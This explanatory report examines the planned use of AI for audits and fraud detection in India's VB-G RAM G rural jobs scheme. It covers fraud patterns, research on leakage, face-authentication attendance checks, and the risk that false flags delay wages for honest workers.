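# AI for planning, audits and fraud detection in India's VB-G RAM G rural jobs scheme

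## The rural jobs guarantee and the plan to use AI in it

India's rural jobs guarantee promises paid manual work to any village household that asks for it. Since 1 July 2026 it has operated under a new law, the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act of 2025 (VB-G RAM G). The name roughly means a guarantee of employment and livelihoods for the villages of a developed India. The Act entitles each rural household to 125 days of work a year on projects such as ponds, roads and embankments. It replaced the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005 (MGNREGA), which guaranteed 100 days.

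A plan to use artificial intelligence in the scheme made the news on 22 July, three weeks after the changeover. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) described AI as a decision-support tool that would point out possible irregularities and study trends, without "automatically approving or rejecting projects". According to the headline, humans would "take final call".

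The assurance in that sentence is only that software will not approve or reject projects, such as a village pond. It does not cover other ways a villager can lose out, for instance when a wage payment stalls because something in the attendance record looks wrong.

### What a flag is

A decision-support tool is software that gives information or a warning to an official, who makes the decision. In fraud detection, the warning is usually a flag, which marks a record, worker, works project or office for checking but does not establish fraud. The software can flag an honest record, which is called a false positive, or miss a fraudulent one, which is called a false negative.

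Suppose software checks 1,000 muster rolls, the attendance lists from which the scheme calculates wages, and 50 of them are fraudulent. It flags 80 rolls, of which 40 are fraudulent. The other 40 flags are false positives, and the 10 fraudulent rolls it missed are false negatives. Its precision, the share of flagged rolls that are fraudulent, is one half. If the operators make the software more sensitive, they will probably catch some of the 10 missed rolls but also bother more honest people.

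Wrong flags add up quickly in a scheme of this size. *Employment Generation Under VB-G RAM G Scheme* (2026), a written reply from the Ministry of Rural Development to the upper house of Parliament, reports that India recorded about 2.28 billion person-days of work in 2025–26, the last year of MGNREGA. A check that wrongly flagged one day in a thousand would have cast doubt on about 2.3 million of them.

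The size of the scheme is also the best reason to want software. IANS's *Rs 7.5 lakh crore to be spent on VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that the rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, put the first day's turnout at more than 5 lakh people at over 50,000 locations. Each site generates attendance records for as long as the work lasts. No audit office can read them all closely, so a person or software has to choose which ones to look at.

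### What changed from MGNREGA

The extra 25 days are the best-known change, but they may not be the most important. The Bill also changes how the costs are divided, according to Rout's (2025) summary for the Delhi institute PRS Legislative Research, *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*.

| | MGNREGA | VB-G RAM G Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed days per household per year | 100 | 125 |
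| Wages for unskilled work | Central government pays all | Centre and state split 60:40 |
| Materials | Centre pays up to three-quarters, state the rest | Centre and state split 60:40 |
| Administration | Centre and state each pay a part | Centre and state split 60:40 |
| Allowance when no work is available | State pays | State pays |
| Compensation for late wages | State pays | State pays |

The split is 90:10 in the north-eastern and Himalayan states. The central government now fixes a "normative allocation" for each state every year, using criteria set in its rules. A state that spends more than its allocation pays the excess itself.

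Chouhan gave ₹300 as the minimum daily wage under the new scheme. Under MGNREGA, the central government paid the whole wage. In most states, the state government now pays ₹120 of that ₹300, and the full ₹300 once it has used up its allocation. Faked attendance therefore now costs states money in wages, which gives them a reason to catch fake workers that they did not have before. But states also save on wages when they pay for fewer days of honest work, so they might be slow to correct their software's false positives. The unemployment allowance counters this incentive, because the state pays it without central help.

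The Ministry of Rural Development gave the central share for 2026–27 as ₹95,692.31 crore (a crore is ten million, so about 957 billion rupees) and expected the total, including the states' share, to exceed ₹1.51 lakh crore. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* gives the Department of Rural Development's budget estimate as ₹1,94,369 crore, so the central share equals about half of it. Chouhan has also spoken of ₹7.5 lakh crore over five years, or ₹1.5 lakh crore a year, which must include the states' money.

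Households may not get the 125 days of work they are guaranteed. They averaged 43 days in 2025–26, the lowest in a decade and down from 50 the year before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26*. The average has not exceeded 52 since 2008–09. Total person-days fell by more than a third between 2021–22 and 2025–26, and over a quarter of that fall came from West Bengal, where recorded work went from 3,642 lakh days to none. The ministry says the number of days varies with the demand that households register. Fraud detection can do little for a family that asks for work and never gets it, because there is no false record to find.

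### From a request for work to a wage

A household registers for the scheme with the Gram Panchayat, the elected village council, which issues it a job card. The new Act calls this a Rozgar Guarantee Card. Any adult in the household who is willing to do unskilled manual work can then apply for work.

If an applicant gets no work within 15 days of applying, the state government owes them an unemployment allowance. Chouhan called the allowance mandatory in an interview reported in News On AIR's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), and Rout lists this duty among the provisions that the Bill kept from MGNREGA. Under a new rule, each state must announce in advance up to 60 days a year, around sowing and harvest, when the scheme's works stop so that farms can find labour. If a state uses all 60, a household has about 305 days in which to fit its 125 days of work.

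The council also draws up a Viksit Gram Panchayat Plan, a list of works under four themes: water security, rural infrastructure, livelihoods, and protection against extreme weather. The priorities are supposed to come from the Gram Sabha, the assembly of all the village's voters. Officials then combine the plan with others at district, state and national level and link it to PM Gati Shakti, the central government's master plan for infrastructure. IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, describes a "Complete Digital Journey" in which digital platforms handle requests for work, map-based planning, technical approval, the work itself, location tagging, wages and the upkeep of the finished asset.

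Once work starts, attendance at the site is recorded in a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, and passed to the muster roll. Workers are paid only after the muster roll closes and a fund transfer order, the electronic instruction to pay, is issued. This sequence comes from the exam-coaching site SuperKalam's summary of a reply by the junior minister Kamlesh Paswan in the lower house. The National Electronic Fund Management System sends the money directly to the worker's bank account. If it arrives late, the state owes compensation.

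Villagers can later compare the records with what they saw and were paid, a check that Indian law calls a social audit. The ministry's accounts office also runs internal audits.

The three announced uses of AI affect a household at different stages. Planning software could affect which works exist near its home. Fraud detection applies between the attendance photograph and the bank transfer, where a mistake harms a worker most directly because they have done the work but have not been paid. An audit usually comes after payment, so a false positive means extra scrutiny for an office and perhaps an unpleasant visit, but rarely leaves a worker without the week's wages.

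### How AI came into the plan

The government introduced the Bill in the lower house on 16 December 2025. According to *Viksit Bharat*, a background paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, the new framework provides for biometric authentication, monitoring by mobile phone, planning with spatial data, real-time dashboards, "AI enabled analytics" and platforms for citizens to take part. The paper presents these systems as a way to verify workers, officials and transactions accurately and to support "timely reporting and corrective action". It does not specify what the analytics would analyse.

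A few pages later, the same paper lists the Bill's key statutory provisions. Those under transparency and accountability are biometric authentication, spatial planning, monitoring by mobile phone and dashboard, weekly public disclosure and a stronger social audit. The list omits AI, which the paper mentioned earlier. Rout, writing from outside the government, gives nearly the same list: biometrics for transactions, geospatial technology for planning and monitoring, app-based dashboards, and weekly disclosure.

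Neither list includes AI, so the Bill probably gave the other tools more weight, but the Act may still mention it. Both documents summarise the Bill as introduced, and a summary can leave out a phrase in a sub-clause or schedule. If a statute requires a tool, the ministry has to provide it and a court can ask whether it has. If the tool rests on general monitoring powers, the ministry can probably introduce, change or drop it by administrative order, and a worker who objects has less legal text to cite.

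Rules will set some of the detail. On 7 August 2026 the ministry published draft rules on auditing the scheme, reproduced in Tax Heal's *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026* (2026). They cite clause (e) of section 24 of the Act and parts of sections 20, 26 and 33 as their legal basis, so section 24 provides at least some audit powers.

A background paper had mentioned AI only briefly, but by the time the Act came into force, the minister was pressing states to use it. On 28 June 2026, Chouhan launched an AI-enabled Rural Internal Audit Portal at a conference in New Delhi. The next day, two days before the scheme began, he urged state governments to strengthen AI-based monitoring, according to IANS's *Use AI to improve transparency and delivery of rural schemes* (2026).

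Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి పనులపై ఏఐ* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report of 15 July whose title means roughly "AI on employment works", described digital planning and AI-based monitoring of the works with drones and satellite images. Officials expected the system to stop fake muster rolls, false measurements of work, and *benami* dealings, in which one person profits under another's name. These problems call for different evidence. A satellite image might show that a pond does not exist, but it is much less useful for telling whether 40 people or 25 dug it.

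The Hindustan Times report followed a week later and emphasized human decisions. A parliamentary committee on personnel and justice had recently taken a similar position on government personnel systems, though not on rural jobs. It asked that final authority in AI-assisted administration stay with "designated human officers", according to Deccan Herald's *Use AI but retain final decision making powers with humans*.

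In October the ministry released a new version of the attendance app that uses AI to check that a live person is in front of the camera. Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026) reports Chouhan as saying that when fake attendance is found, the transfer of funds for that work stops automatically until somebody corrects the record. The report does not make clear whether the software or an official determines that the attendance is fake. If the software does, it is doing more than supporting decisions about wages, even though no project has been rejected. Because the stop applies to the work and not only to the suspect entry, honest workers on the same site could also have to wait for their wages.

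### What is public about the tools

The known makers of these tools are mostly public bodies. The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, gave technical support for the audit portal, and the idea for it came from the ministry's Chief Controller of Accounts, according to the Centre's *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026). Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026) reports that the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and "relevant technical agencies" helped with the new attendance app.

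A third tool, BhuPRAHARI, is older than the scheme. The ministry developed it with IIT Delhi to track the assets that rural employment programmes create, using AI and geospatial data, according to The Statesman's *India AI Mission modeled to address real-world challenges*. Drishti IAS, another exam-coaching site and so not the strongest authority, says BhuPRAHARI will now cover assets built under VB-G RAM G.

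The background paper of December 2025 uses the phrase "AI enabled analytics" once and does not specify what kind of AI it means. The phrase could describe a few fixed rules written by an official, such as a warning whenever one bank account receives wages for several workers. It could also describe a statistical model that looks for unusual offices, or a neural network that compares photographs. These systems fail in different ways. An official can read a rule and explain it to the person it caught, but even the engineers who trained a neural network may find its output hard to explain.

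In its July reply to Parliament, the ministry gave the scheme's budget as a central share and an expected total, with no separate line for software. The reply came two days after the Hindustan Times report and does not mention AI. It describes a "comprehensive online Management Information System" for monitoring the scheme in real time, and the tracking of wage payments to see where they are stuck. The omission of AI does not mean much, because the opposition member Derek O'Brien had asked about jobs, funding and late wages.

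According to the October account of the attendance app, fake attendance continued under the previous version after face authentication arrived in March, partly because people held up a photograph to the camera instead of a face. These false negatives were common enough for the ministry to commission a fix. The report gives no figures for them, or for how often the new check rejects workers who are really there. The second figure would matter most to a labourer being photographed in bad light with a cheap phone.

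A fair test of the fraud tools would need that rate and the share of flags that prove correct when officials follow them up, broken down by state because phone coverage and record-keeping vary widely between states. It would also need a hand-checked sample of records that the software did not flag, because without one nobody can estimate how much fraud it misses.

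## How money is lost in public works, and how much

Officials mostly steal from the jobs scheme by falsifying its records. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) split theft from the wage budget in the eastern state of Odisha into two kinds. An official can pay workers less than they earned, which robs the workers, or report more work than they did, which robs the taxpayer. Suppose a worker does 10 days of work at a legal wage of ₹55 a day, and the official pays him ₹45 a day but reports 20 days. The government pays ₹1,100, the worker gets ₹450 and the official keeps ₹650, of which ₹100 came from the worker and ₹550 from the taxpayer.

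Underpaid workers have a reason to complain, but workers lost nothing when days they hadn't worked were recorded in their names, because MGNREGA had no fixed budget and the theft did not reduce the money available for wages. The new Act might change this. If a state is reluctant to spend beyond its allocation, fake days use up money that could have paid for real ones.

### The main frauds

To invent a worker, someone in the village council creates a job card for a person who does not exist, has died or already holds a card, and then adds the name to a muster roll. In Odisha in 2007, the council paid most wages in cash, so an official needed little help to take the money. Wages now go to a bank account, so the official needs one in the right name, and whoever controls that account gains. The Hans India's *MGNREGA Faces Widespread Scrutiny As Audit Uncovers Fake Projects* (2026), on ministry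 inspections in 55 districts, lists payments to the dead, several job cards for one person and collusion by some bank staff. Fake workers can leave odd entries in the records. In Himachal Pradesh, the national auditor searched for workers aged over 90 and for the same household head on different job cards, according to CAG of India's *Data led Hybrid Audit on the execution of works*. Either could be innocent, since some workers may be that old and two men can share a name.

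A simpler fraud is to credit a real worker with days they did not work. The card and the account are genuine, but the wage now goes directly to the worker, so the official presumably has to agree a split with them. The muster roll then lists more workers than are at the site. Inspectors in Uttar Pradesh found dozens of labourers listed but nobody working. Attendance photographs should make this fraud harder, though people misuse those too. Dates can also reveal it. In Odisha, the number of invented days dropped sharply on major holidays, apparently because officials thought it risky to report work then.

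Some theft happens after the worker has been paid. A middleman or official demands a share of the wage, or withdraws the cash on the worker's behalf and keeps part of it. Every entry in the scheme's records is still true, so software that reads muster rolls can't detect the theft, and somebody has to ask the worker.

Using machines in place of labourers is a different kind of fraud, because the village may still get its pond. A contractor with an excavator finishes sooner than a crew with spades, but the law bars contractors and the scheme pays unskilled wages only to named people. To collect the wages, somebody has to list villagers who did not dig. The contractor and the officials gain, and labourers lose the work. At the launch of the audit portal in June, Chouhan named machines among the old scheme's irregularities, along with fake attendance and muster-roll errors, according to Ease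 My Prep's *New portal for social auditing of rural schemes launched* (2026). A pond finished long before its muster rolls end is one sign of this fraud.

Officials also bill for works that were never done, or bill twice for the same work. This usually takes more people, since one official has to certify the work and another has to approve payment. The Hans India reports that nearly ₹20 crore was withdrawn from a village council's funds in Bhagalpur, Bihar, with no work done. Farmers in nearby Munger alleged repeated withdrawals for cleaning a canal that nobody cleaned, and floods then damaged their crops. Daily Excelsior's *Corruption and Irregularities under Mahatma Gandhi NREGA* adds that officials split large works into small ones so that lower offices could approve them. Signs of these frauds include missing photographs, two works at one location, or several works just under an approval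 limit. Satellite images would be little help with the canal, which looks much the same from above whether or not anyone has cleaned it.

In materials fraud, a supplier bills for more cement than it delivers, or overcharges for it, and shares the difference with the official who approves the bill. In July 2026 investigators in Chhattisgarh charged eight former council officials over purchases that allegedly bypassed the tender rules, according to Hindustan Times' *C’garh MGNREGA graft case* (2026). Repeated purchases from one vendor and missing tax papers are warning signs. The Himachal Pradesh auditors searched a list of 27,213 ongoing works for those with heavy spending on materials and 33 or fewer person-days of labour.

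An essay in the South Asia Citizens Wire archive argues that inflated bills are much harder to prevent than fake muster-roll entries. That seems right, because a villager can say whether she worked on Tuesday but probably not how many bags of cement went into a culvert. Even so, more money was lost through wages in Odisha, where Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that officials stole more from the labour budget than they could have taken from the entire materials budget.

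### Official workdays against household interviews

Niehaus and Sukhtankar measured theft by comparing the government's records with workers' own accounts. They sampled work recorded between March and June 2007 in three Odisha districts, then asked people in the 1,938 households listed how many days they had worked and how much they had received. The government had spent $4.08 for every dollar that reached a worker, which means about 75% of the money was missing.

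On 1 May of that year, Odisha raised the daily wage from ₹55 to ₹70. Workers' actual pay did not rise, even though most of them knew about the change, and the government's cost for each dollar workers received rose to $5.03. But theft fell on projects that paid by the amount of earth moved, where the new wage did not apply. The researchers attribute this to officials taking more care not to lose their posts, because they now expected to steal more in future. They roughly estimate that theft rose 64% less than it would have after a temporary wage increase.

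A six-month pilot could make a fraud-detection tool look more effective than it would be in permanent use. During a short crackdown, an official can still expect to steal later, so he has a strong reason to behave until it ends and keep his post. A permanent crackdown makes the post less lucrative, so he has less reason to protect it and may steal more in places the checks do not reach.

The 75% figure comes from a few poor districts in the scheme's second year, so it is not a reliable estimate for India today. For the country as a whole, researchers compare official workdays with the days that people report in national household surveys. Imbert and Papp's *Estimating leakages in India's Employment Guarantee* confirmed 51% of official days in 2007–08, 71% in 2009–10 and 80% in 2011–12. If anything, these shares are too high, because they include work on any public project, not just this scheme.

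The improvement may not have lasted. In *Preventing Corruption*, Drèze and Somanchi (2026) use more recent labour force surveys to estimate that the confirmed share has fallen again, perhaps to 40%. They warn that these surveys may not record the scheme's work reliably. If the share was 40% in 2025–26, household surveys would not confirm about 1.4 billion of the 2.28 billion recorded person-days.

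The government says reforms after 2014, including links to Aadhaar (India's biometric identity number), location-tagged assets and electronic payment, made the scheme more transparent. But Drèze and Somanchi's estimates of leakage rose over roughly the same years, which casts doubt on the view that more technology means less theft. The technology did not necessarily cause the increase, and leakage might have been even higher without it.

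### The Bihar experiment

*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that a change in record-keeping can reduce theft. It tested a new way of releasing money in Bihar. Under the old system, a village council received an advance. When the money ran out, the council asked for more and certified that it had spent the last instalment, without naming any workers. The names reached the public database months later, and by then a villager might have moved away or forgotten which weeks she worked.

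Under the new system, the council got wage money only after officials had entered each worker's name and pay in a database. The entry triggered the transfer automatically, so officials in the district and the block (a group of village councils) no longer had to approve it. From September 2012 to March 2013, the state used the new system in 69 randomly chosen blocks and kept the old one in 126.

Spending fell by 24% in the reformed blocks. To check whether this reflected less theft or just less work, the researchers surveyed 9,670 households, and found no drop in jobs, wages or completed projects. The survey is imprecise because few of those households had worked in the scheme, but two other checks also suggest that theft fell. The median wealth declared by officials was 14% lower in the reformed blocks than elsewhere. When the researchers matched the scheme's workers against a census, the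 share of single-worker households with no match was also 5% lower. Santhosh Mathew, a co-author, had helped design the reform as head of the state's rural development department, but random selection and several independent data sources leave less room for bias than usual.

The census match also shows how easily software could accuse the wrong person. In the blocks without the reform, the algorithm matched 67% of job cards with one worker but only 28% of cards with several, because two names are harder to match than one. Spelling differences can also prevent a match. These errors largely cancel out when researchers compare groups of blocks, but if officials acted on individual mismatches, a household could lose its job card because a clerk spelled a name differently.

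The reform saved the government money but delayed workers' wages. Officials lobbied hard against it, and Bihar dropped it after seven months. The only figures available at that point showed lower spending and slower wage payments, so opponents could say that the reform was wrecking the scheme. The central government later introduced a similar system across India, and labour spending fell by 19% and stayed down for several years. That result is hard to reconcile with Drèze and Somanchi's estimates. The recent surveys may miss a lot of real work, or officials may have found new ways to steal after the period that Banerjee and colleagues studied.

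The reform, which did not require AI, worked by making officials name the workers before the money was transferred, while an auditor could still find and question those workers.

### What auditors find and recover

Official totals come mostly from social audits. Lagatar News' *Rs 935 crore misappropriated in NREGA schemes in last four years* (2021) gives the earliest figure in the table below. The later figures come from Angad's *Fund misappropriation in most states* (2025) and two newspaper reports by Shanmugha Sundaram J, *Rs 900 cr misappropriated under MGNREGA in 5 years across India* and *MGNREGS*.

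| Period | Found misappropriated (₹ crore) | Recovered (₹ crore) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years to 2021 | 935 | 12.5 | 1.3% |
| 2020–21 to 2024–25 | 889.19 | 110.87 | 12.5% |
| 2024–25 alone, to 29 March | 193.67 | 10.29 | 5.3% |
| 2020–21 to 2025–26 | about 1,000 | 122.66 | 12.3% |

The last row includes ₹110.89 crore from 2025–26, when auditors had covered only a third of village councils. Recovery is slow partly because cases stay open. In 2024–25, officials closed about 16,000 of 149,000 cases. Finding more fraud would add to this backlog unless officials also closed more cases.

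Daily Excelsior probably misreports how much was recovered in 2025–26. It says that "only" ₹293.47 crore of a recoverable ₹302.45 crore came back, which is about 97%, yet it complains of weak enforcement. The complaint makes sense if ₹293.47 crore is the amount still outstanding. Recovery would then be about 3%, much closer to the other figures.

The totals also vary widely by state. Angad's figures for 2024–25 include these three:

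| State | Central funds (₹ crore) | Found misappropriated (₹ crore) | Recovered (₹ crore) | Found per ₹1,000 crore of central funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 7,558.95 | 45.57 | 0.79 | 6.0 |
| Karnataka | 5,557.32 | 41.58 | 3.38 | 7.5 |
| Bihar | 6,723.31 | 2.66 | 0.06 | 0.4 |

Reported fraud is 15 times as high in Andhra Pradesh as in Bihar, much more likely because Andhra Pradesh's auditors look harder than because the state is more corrupt. A state that does no audits reports no fraud, and audit coverage varies widely. Southern states audited over 95% of their village councils, Shanmugha Sundaram J reports, while Jharkhand, Punjab and Haryana audited fewer than half and Maharashtra fewer than a quarter.

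The quality of audits matters as well as their number. In the months after the Bihar experiment, audits found irregularities 10% of the time in the reformed blocks and 5% of the time in the others, although other evidence suggests that less money had leaked in the reformed blocks. Better records had made cheating easier to spot, so the audit results alone would have wrongly suggested that the reform doubled fraud.

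A working AI fraud detector should, at first, increase the misappropriation a state reports, and states have reason to worry about that. The central government stopped West Bengal's funds in March 2022, citing misappropriation, though most other states also reported misappropriation and kept their funding.

The national totals also fall far short of the real loss. In 2024–25 auditors found ₹193.67 crore missing from a scheme with a budget of ₹86,000 crore, or about 0.2%. Even if only 5% of the budget leaked, far less than any of the survey comparisons suggest, auditors found less than a twentieth of the missing money. They do not visit every village, and workers who shared the proceeds are unlikely to tell them.

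In Jharkhand, the national auditor found that the scheme's online data did not match the department's certified accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *CAG detects irregularities in PMAY-G, Jal Jeevan Mission, MGNREGA implementation in Jharkhand* (2026). Software that reads only the online data would not detect the mismatch.

### Late wages and missing work

Some of the scheme's largest failures are late payments rather than theft. On 1 June 2026, workers in Madhya Pradesh were owed ₹1,661 crore in wages, according to Free Press Journal's *Fund Crunch Hits MGNREGA In MP, Districts Await Money*. That is more than all the misappropriation auditors found across India in six years. The wages were late because the state had run short of funds, and it had asked the central government for more. Angel One's *Centre Releases ₹81,502.62 Crore Under MGNREGS In FY26* (2026), citing a reply in Parliament,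 reports that unpaid bills for wages, materials and administration stood at ₹18,862 crore nationally in March.

Late wages can also lead to false entries in the records. *A Short History of MGNREGA* (Drèze and Rahul R., 2025) describes a practice in some states, at least in the past, of dating work later than it was done to hide the delay in paying for it. A fraud detector might reasonably flag such an entry, since the worker was not on site that day. But she did the work, and stopping her wage would make her wait even longer.

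Delay may also encourage theft. Drèze and Somanchi describe a vicious circle of underfunding, erratic wages, discouraged workers and high leakage. In its *Nineteenth Report* (2025), Parliament's Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj criticised the ministry for keeping the budget at ₹86,000 crore since 2023–24.

Corruption also keeps some people from getting work at all. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that in 2009–10, 77% of Bihar households that wanted work from the scheme could not get it, compared with 27% in Andhra Pradesh. *Is a Decentralized Right-to-Work Policy Feasible?* (Ravallion, 2019) attributes the rationing of jobs in poor areas to local corruption and the cost of running the scheme locally, and warns that reforms from the centre can backfire.

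Until 2014, villagers could turn up at a site and work. That year the government imposed electronic muster rolls, which required them to register first, and person-days fell by a quarter. Drèze and Rahul R. give the new rolls as one possible reason for the fall, and the new government's hostility to the scheme as another.

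## Identity checks, attendance photographs and work-site locations

Software that looks for fraud in the jobs scheme can only compare existing records. The work-site supervisor, often another villager, enters many of them on a phone. A worker leaves a record at six points between registering and receiving a wage, and she can lose the work or the money if a check fails at any of them.

| Step | What goes on record | Who records it | If the check fails |
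|---|---|---|---|
| Job card | The adults in the household | Village council | Nobody in the household can apply for work |
| e-KYC | A match between the worker and her Aadhaar record | Supervisor | The attendance app does not accept her |
| Face authentication | A match of her face on each day of work | Supervisor | She has no attendance for the day, unless she is exempt |
| Site photograph | A picture with its time and location | Supervisor | Officials can reject the attendance or hold the wage |
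| Measurement | The amount of work finished | Engineer or technical assistant | The wage shrinks or waits |
| Payment | The transfer and the account that received it | Payment system and bank | The money bounces, or lands in an account she did not expect |

The term e-KYC comes from banking and means electronic "know your customer". In this scheme, supervisors photograph each worker and upload the picture to the attendance app, according to Scroll's *27 lakh MGNREGA workers deleted between October 10 and November 14*. E-KYC is meant to confirm that the person on the job card is the person with that Aadhaar number. Workers complete it once, while the face check at the site is a separate daily requirement, according to a report on Andhra Pradesh by LibTech India (2025), a consortium of academics and activists.

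Accounts differ on when face matching became part of e-KYC. The Wire reports that workers had until 31 October 2025 to complete face authentication, while LibTech India (2026) dates the addition of face matching to early 2026. The two sources may be describing different versions of the check.

Measurement is the only step that records how much work was done rather than who did it. An engineer or assistant measures the pond or embankment and enters the result in a measurement book, which is now electronic. If the norm for a certain soil is two cubic metres per person per day, 20 people working for six days should dig out 240 cubic metres. If the engineer finds only 150, either some of the 20 were never there or the ground was harder than the norm assumes. Where the scheme pays by the amount of earth moved, an honest crew on hard ground also earns less.

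Since January 2024, the scheme has paid wages through Aadhaar. The payment order includes the worker's Aadhaar number, and the money goes to the bank account she most recently linked to that number. An official who invents a worker therefore needs an Aadhaar number for her as well as an account. But a real worker who has two accounts may look for her wage in the wrong one.

### The attendance app and the 2025 circular

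The government launched the National Mobile Monitoring System in 2021 and made it compulsory at most MGNREGA sites from January 2023. A supervisor used a phone to mark attendance and photograph the crew twice a day, and the phone added the time and location. *Appscape October 2025* (2025), published in the National Informatics Centre's magazine, *Informatics*, says these photographs ensure that worker presence is "accurately documented".

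Three months earlier, the ministry had given the states a rather different account in a circular of 8 July 2025, which listed ways people were misusing the app. Some supervisors uploaded irrelevant pictures, or photographed an old photograph instead of the workers. Others used a picture of the same workers for several muster rolls, or skipped the afternoon photograph. Sometimes the number of people in the picture, or the mix of men and women, did not match the muster roll.

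A group photograph can show that about 20 people stood somewhere at ten in the morning, but not who they were. The supervisor entered the names in the app separately, so someone could upload a picture of anything and the attendance would stand until a person checked the picture.

The circular ordered people to start checking the photographs. Village council staff had to check all of them, and block, district and state officials had to check smaller shares. Sanskriti IAS, an exam-coaching site, also describes the requirement for village council staff.

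As a rough estimate, if an average site has 20 workers, the 2.28 billion person-days of 2025–26 come to 114 million days of site work, or 228 million photographs at two a day. India has roughly 250,000 village councils, so each would have to check about 900 photographs a year, which is manageable. An average block would receive more than 30,000 a year, and its officials have other work. But village councils also run most of the works, so the people with enough time to check every photograph are often colleagues of the person who took it, and sometimes share the proceeds of any fraud.

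Manual checks could not identify individual workers from group photographs, so the ministry turned to face authentication. The phone photographs one worker, and software reduces the face to a set of numbers and compares them with those from a stored picture. The software accepts the worker if the similarity between the two sets meets a threshold chosen by the operator. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine workers, especially those whose faces have changed since the stored picture was taken or who stand in poor light.

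The Pulitzer Center reports that Saurabh K. Tiwari, a senior official responsible for benefit transfers, said in December 2025 that nearly 99% of applications in India's social benefit transfers used biometric authentication, and that most of these relied on faces. According to Andhrajyothy, face authentication began at the jobs scheme's work sites in March 2026, four months before the new Act took effect.

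### Fake attendance since July 2026

Within eight weeks of the changeover, officials were investigating fraud that had apparently got past the face check on a large scale. On 21 August 2026, the ministry and the Rajasthan government discussed about 2.56 lakh (256,000) cases of duplicate photographs in the state's face authentications. Jaisalmer district accounted for 2.05 lakh of them, according to Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026).

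Hemant Swaroop Mathur, the state official leading the inquiry, suspected that somebody had built a copy of the official app and used it to enter false data. The real app is supposed to accept attendance only within 50 metres of the registered site. Inspectors had reports of people marking attendance from farther away, and found attendance recorded for workers whose photographs were missing. Five teams visited villages in the area and in most places found no workers and no work, though money had already gone to bank accounts.

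Six named places account for almost nine-tenths of the district's cases, including 59,715 in Pochhina and 45,611 in Myajlar. If all of Pochhina's cases date from after 1 July, somebody there reused more than 1,100 photographs a day. Random software errors would have been spread across the whole state, so this concentration, together with the empty work sites, is strong evidence of organised fraud. It does not show that every flagged entry was false. Mathur's teams found no workers in "most areas", so honest people in the other areas may have been flagged.

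Jaisalmer also shows a weakness that a better face-matching model would not fix. A copied app can send the server an old picture and an invented location, and the server cannot see the site to check them. The location check can also fail crews who are working properly. A road or canal can be far longer than 50 metres, so a crew might be too far from the point that officials registered.

The version of the app that Chouhan launched on 23 October addresses some of this. It tests for a live person, checks the phone's security and includes measures against copying and tampering, according to the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026). Separate software compares photographs and flags suspicious or reused ones.

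Chouhan also said that wage lists and fund transfer orders wait until somebody has verified the flagged entries, so a flag can apparently stop payment before any official has found fraud. Nai Dunia (2026), another Hindi newspaper, adds in a report on the app's arrival in Chhattisgarh that officials must also check the electronic measurement book before they release wages. This second check could stop some frauds that photographs cannot, since real people can stand beside a pond that an excavator dug, but it also adds another point at which wages can be delayed.

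| | Before face authentication | From March 2026 | Version launched in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence of attendance | Photographs of the crew | A match of each worker's face | A face match with a test for a live person |
| Known way to cheat | Unrelated or reused pictures | A photograph held up to the camera; a suspected copy of the app | None reported so far |
| Where there is no signal | Risk of losing the record | Risk of a failed match | Offline attendance, uploaded later |

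The last column shows no recorded cheating mostly because the app is so new. Chhattisgarh had not yet introduced it on 27 October.

### Failed checks and lost workdays

A person committing fraud can retry a failed check with a better trick, but an honest worker who fails may just go home. LibTech India found in its fieldwork that people in some places were denied work because they could not complete e-KYC or the facial-recognition step. Success depended on a working phone, a connection, a usable picture and a trained person to take it. People who had left the village for seasonal work could miss the registration drive.

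Even if the face check rejected genuine workers on only 2 days in every 100, a household that worked all 125 guaranteed days would lose two and a half days' pay, or ₹750 at the minimum wage of ₹300. The losses would probably be spread unevenly. Most workers might never be rejected, while one with an old Aadhaar photograph or a scarred face might be rejected every week.

The ministry has made some allowance for this. According to Andhrajyothy, the October rules let sites without a mobile signal record attendance offline, and exempt people such as the elderly and disabled when the technology fails. It is less clear what happens to a healthy 35-year-old whose face does not match. Offline entries can also arrive hours later, which makes them harder to check while the crew is still there. That is acceptable if the alternative is turning away everyone who works at a site without a signal.

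LibTech India wanted broader protection. After the President assented to the Act, it argued in a statement reported in Siasat's *No new anti-graft measures in VB-G RAM G* that workers must be able to ask for work, mark attendance, complain and collect their pay without digital tools. It said that under MGNREGA, officials had come to treat work missing from the central database as if it had never been done. It also warned that even well-meaning officials might push workers out of the system to improve dashboard figures.

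The government argues that biometric checks will remove the fake workers who drained money from the old scheme. The fraud in Jaisalmer supports its view that the problem is real and that photographs alone cannot solve it. But that fraud also happened after face authentication had begun, and people had to visit the villages to confirm it. A paper alternative to the app would create another opportunity for fraud, so someone would have to inspect the paper records. The argument for allowing one anyway is that the law guarantees work to the household, even if the supervisor's phone doesn't work.

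### Deleted workers

A worker who fails a daily check can lose a day's pay, but one who is deleted from the database can lose access to the scheme. Officials may have good reason to delete someone who has died, moved away or registered twice. In July 2023, Giriraj Singh, the minister at the time, told the lower house that about 5.18 crore workers (51.8 million) had been deleted in 2022–23, up from 1.49 crore the year before. The increase came as the government was moving wages to the Aadhaar payment system. In Andhra Pradesh, officials deleted nearly 78 lakh workers that year, according to LibTech India (2025).

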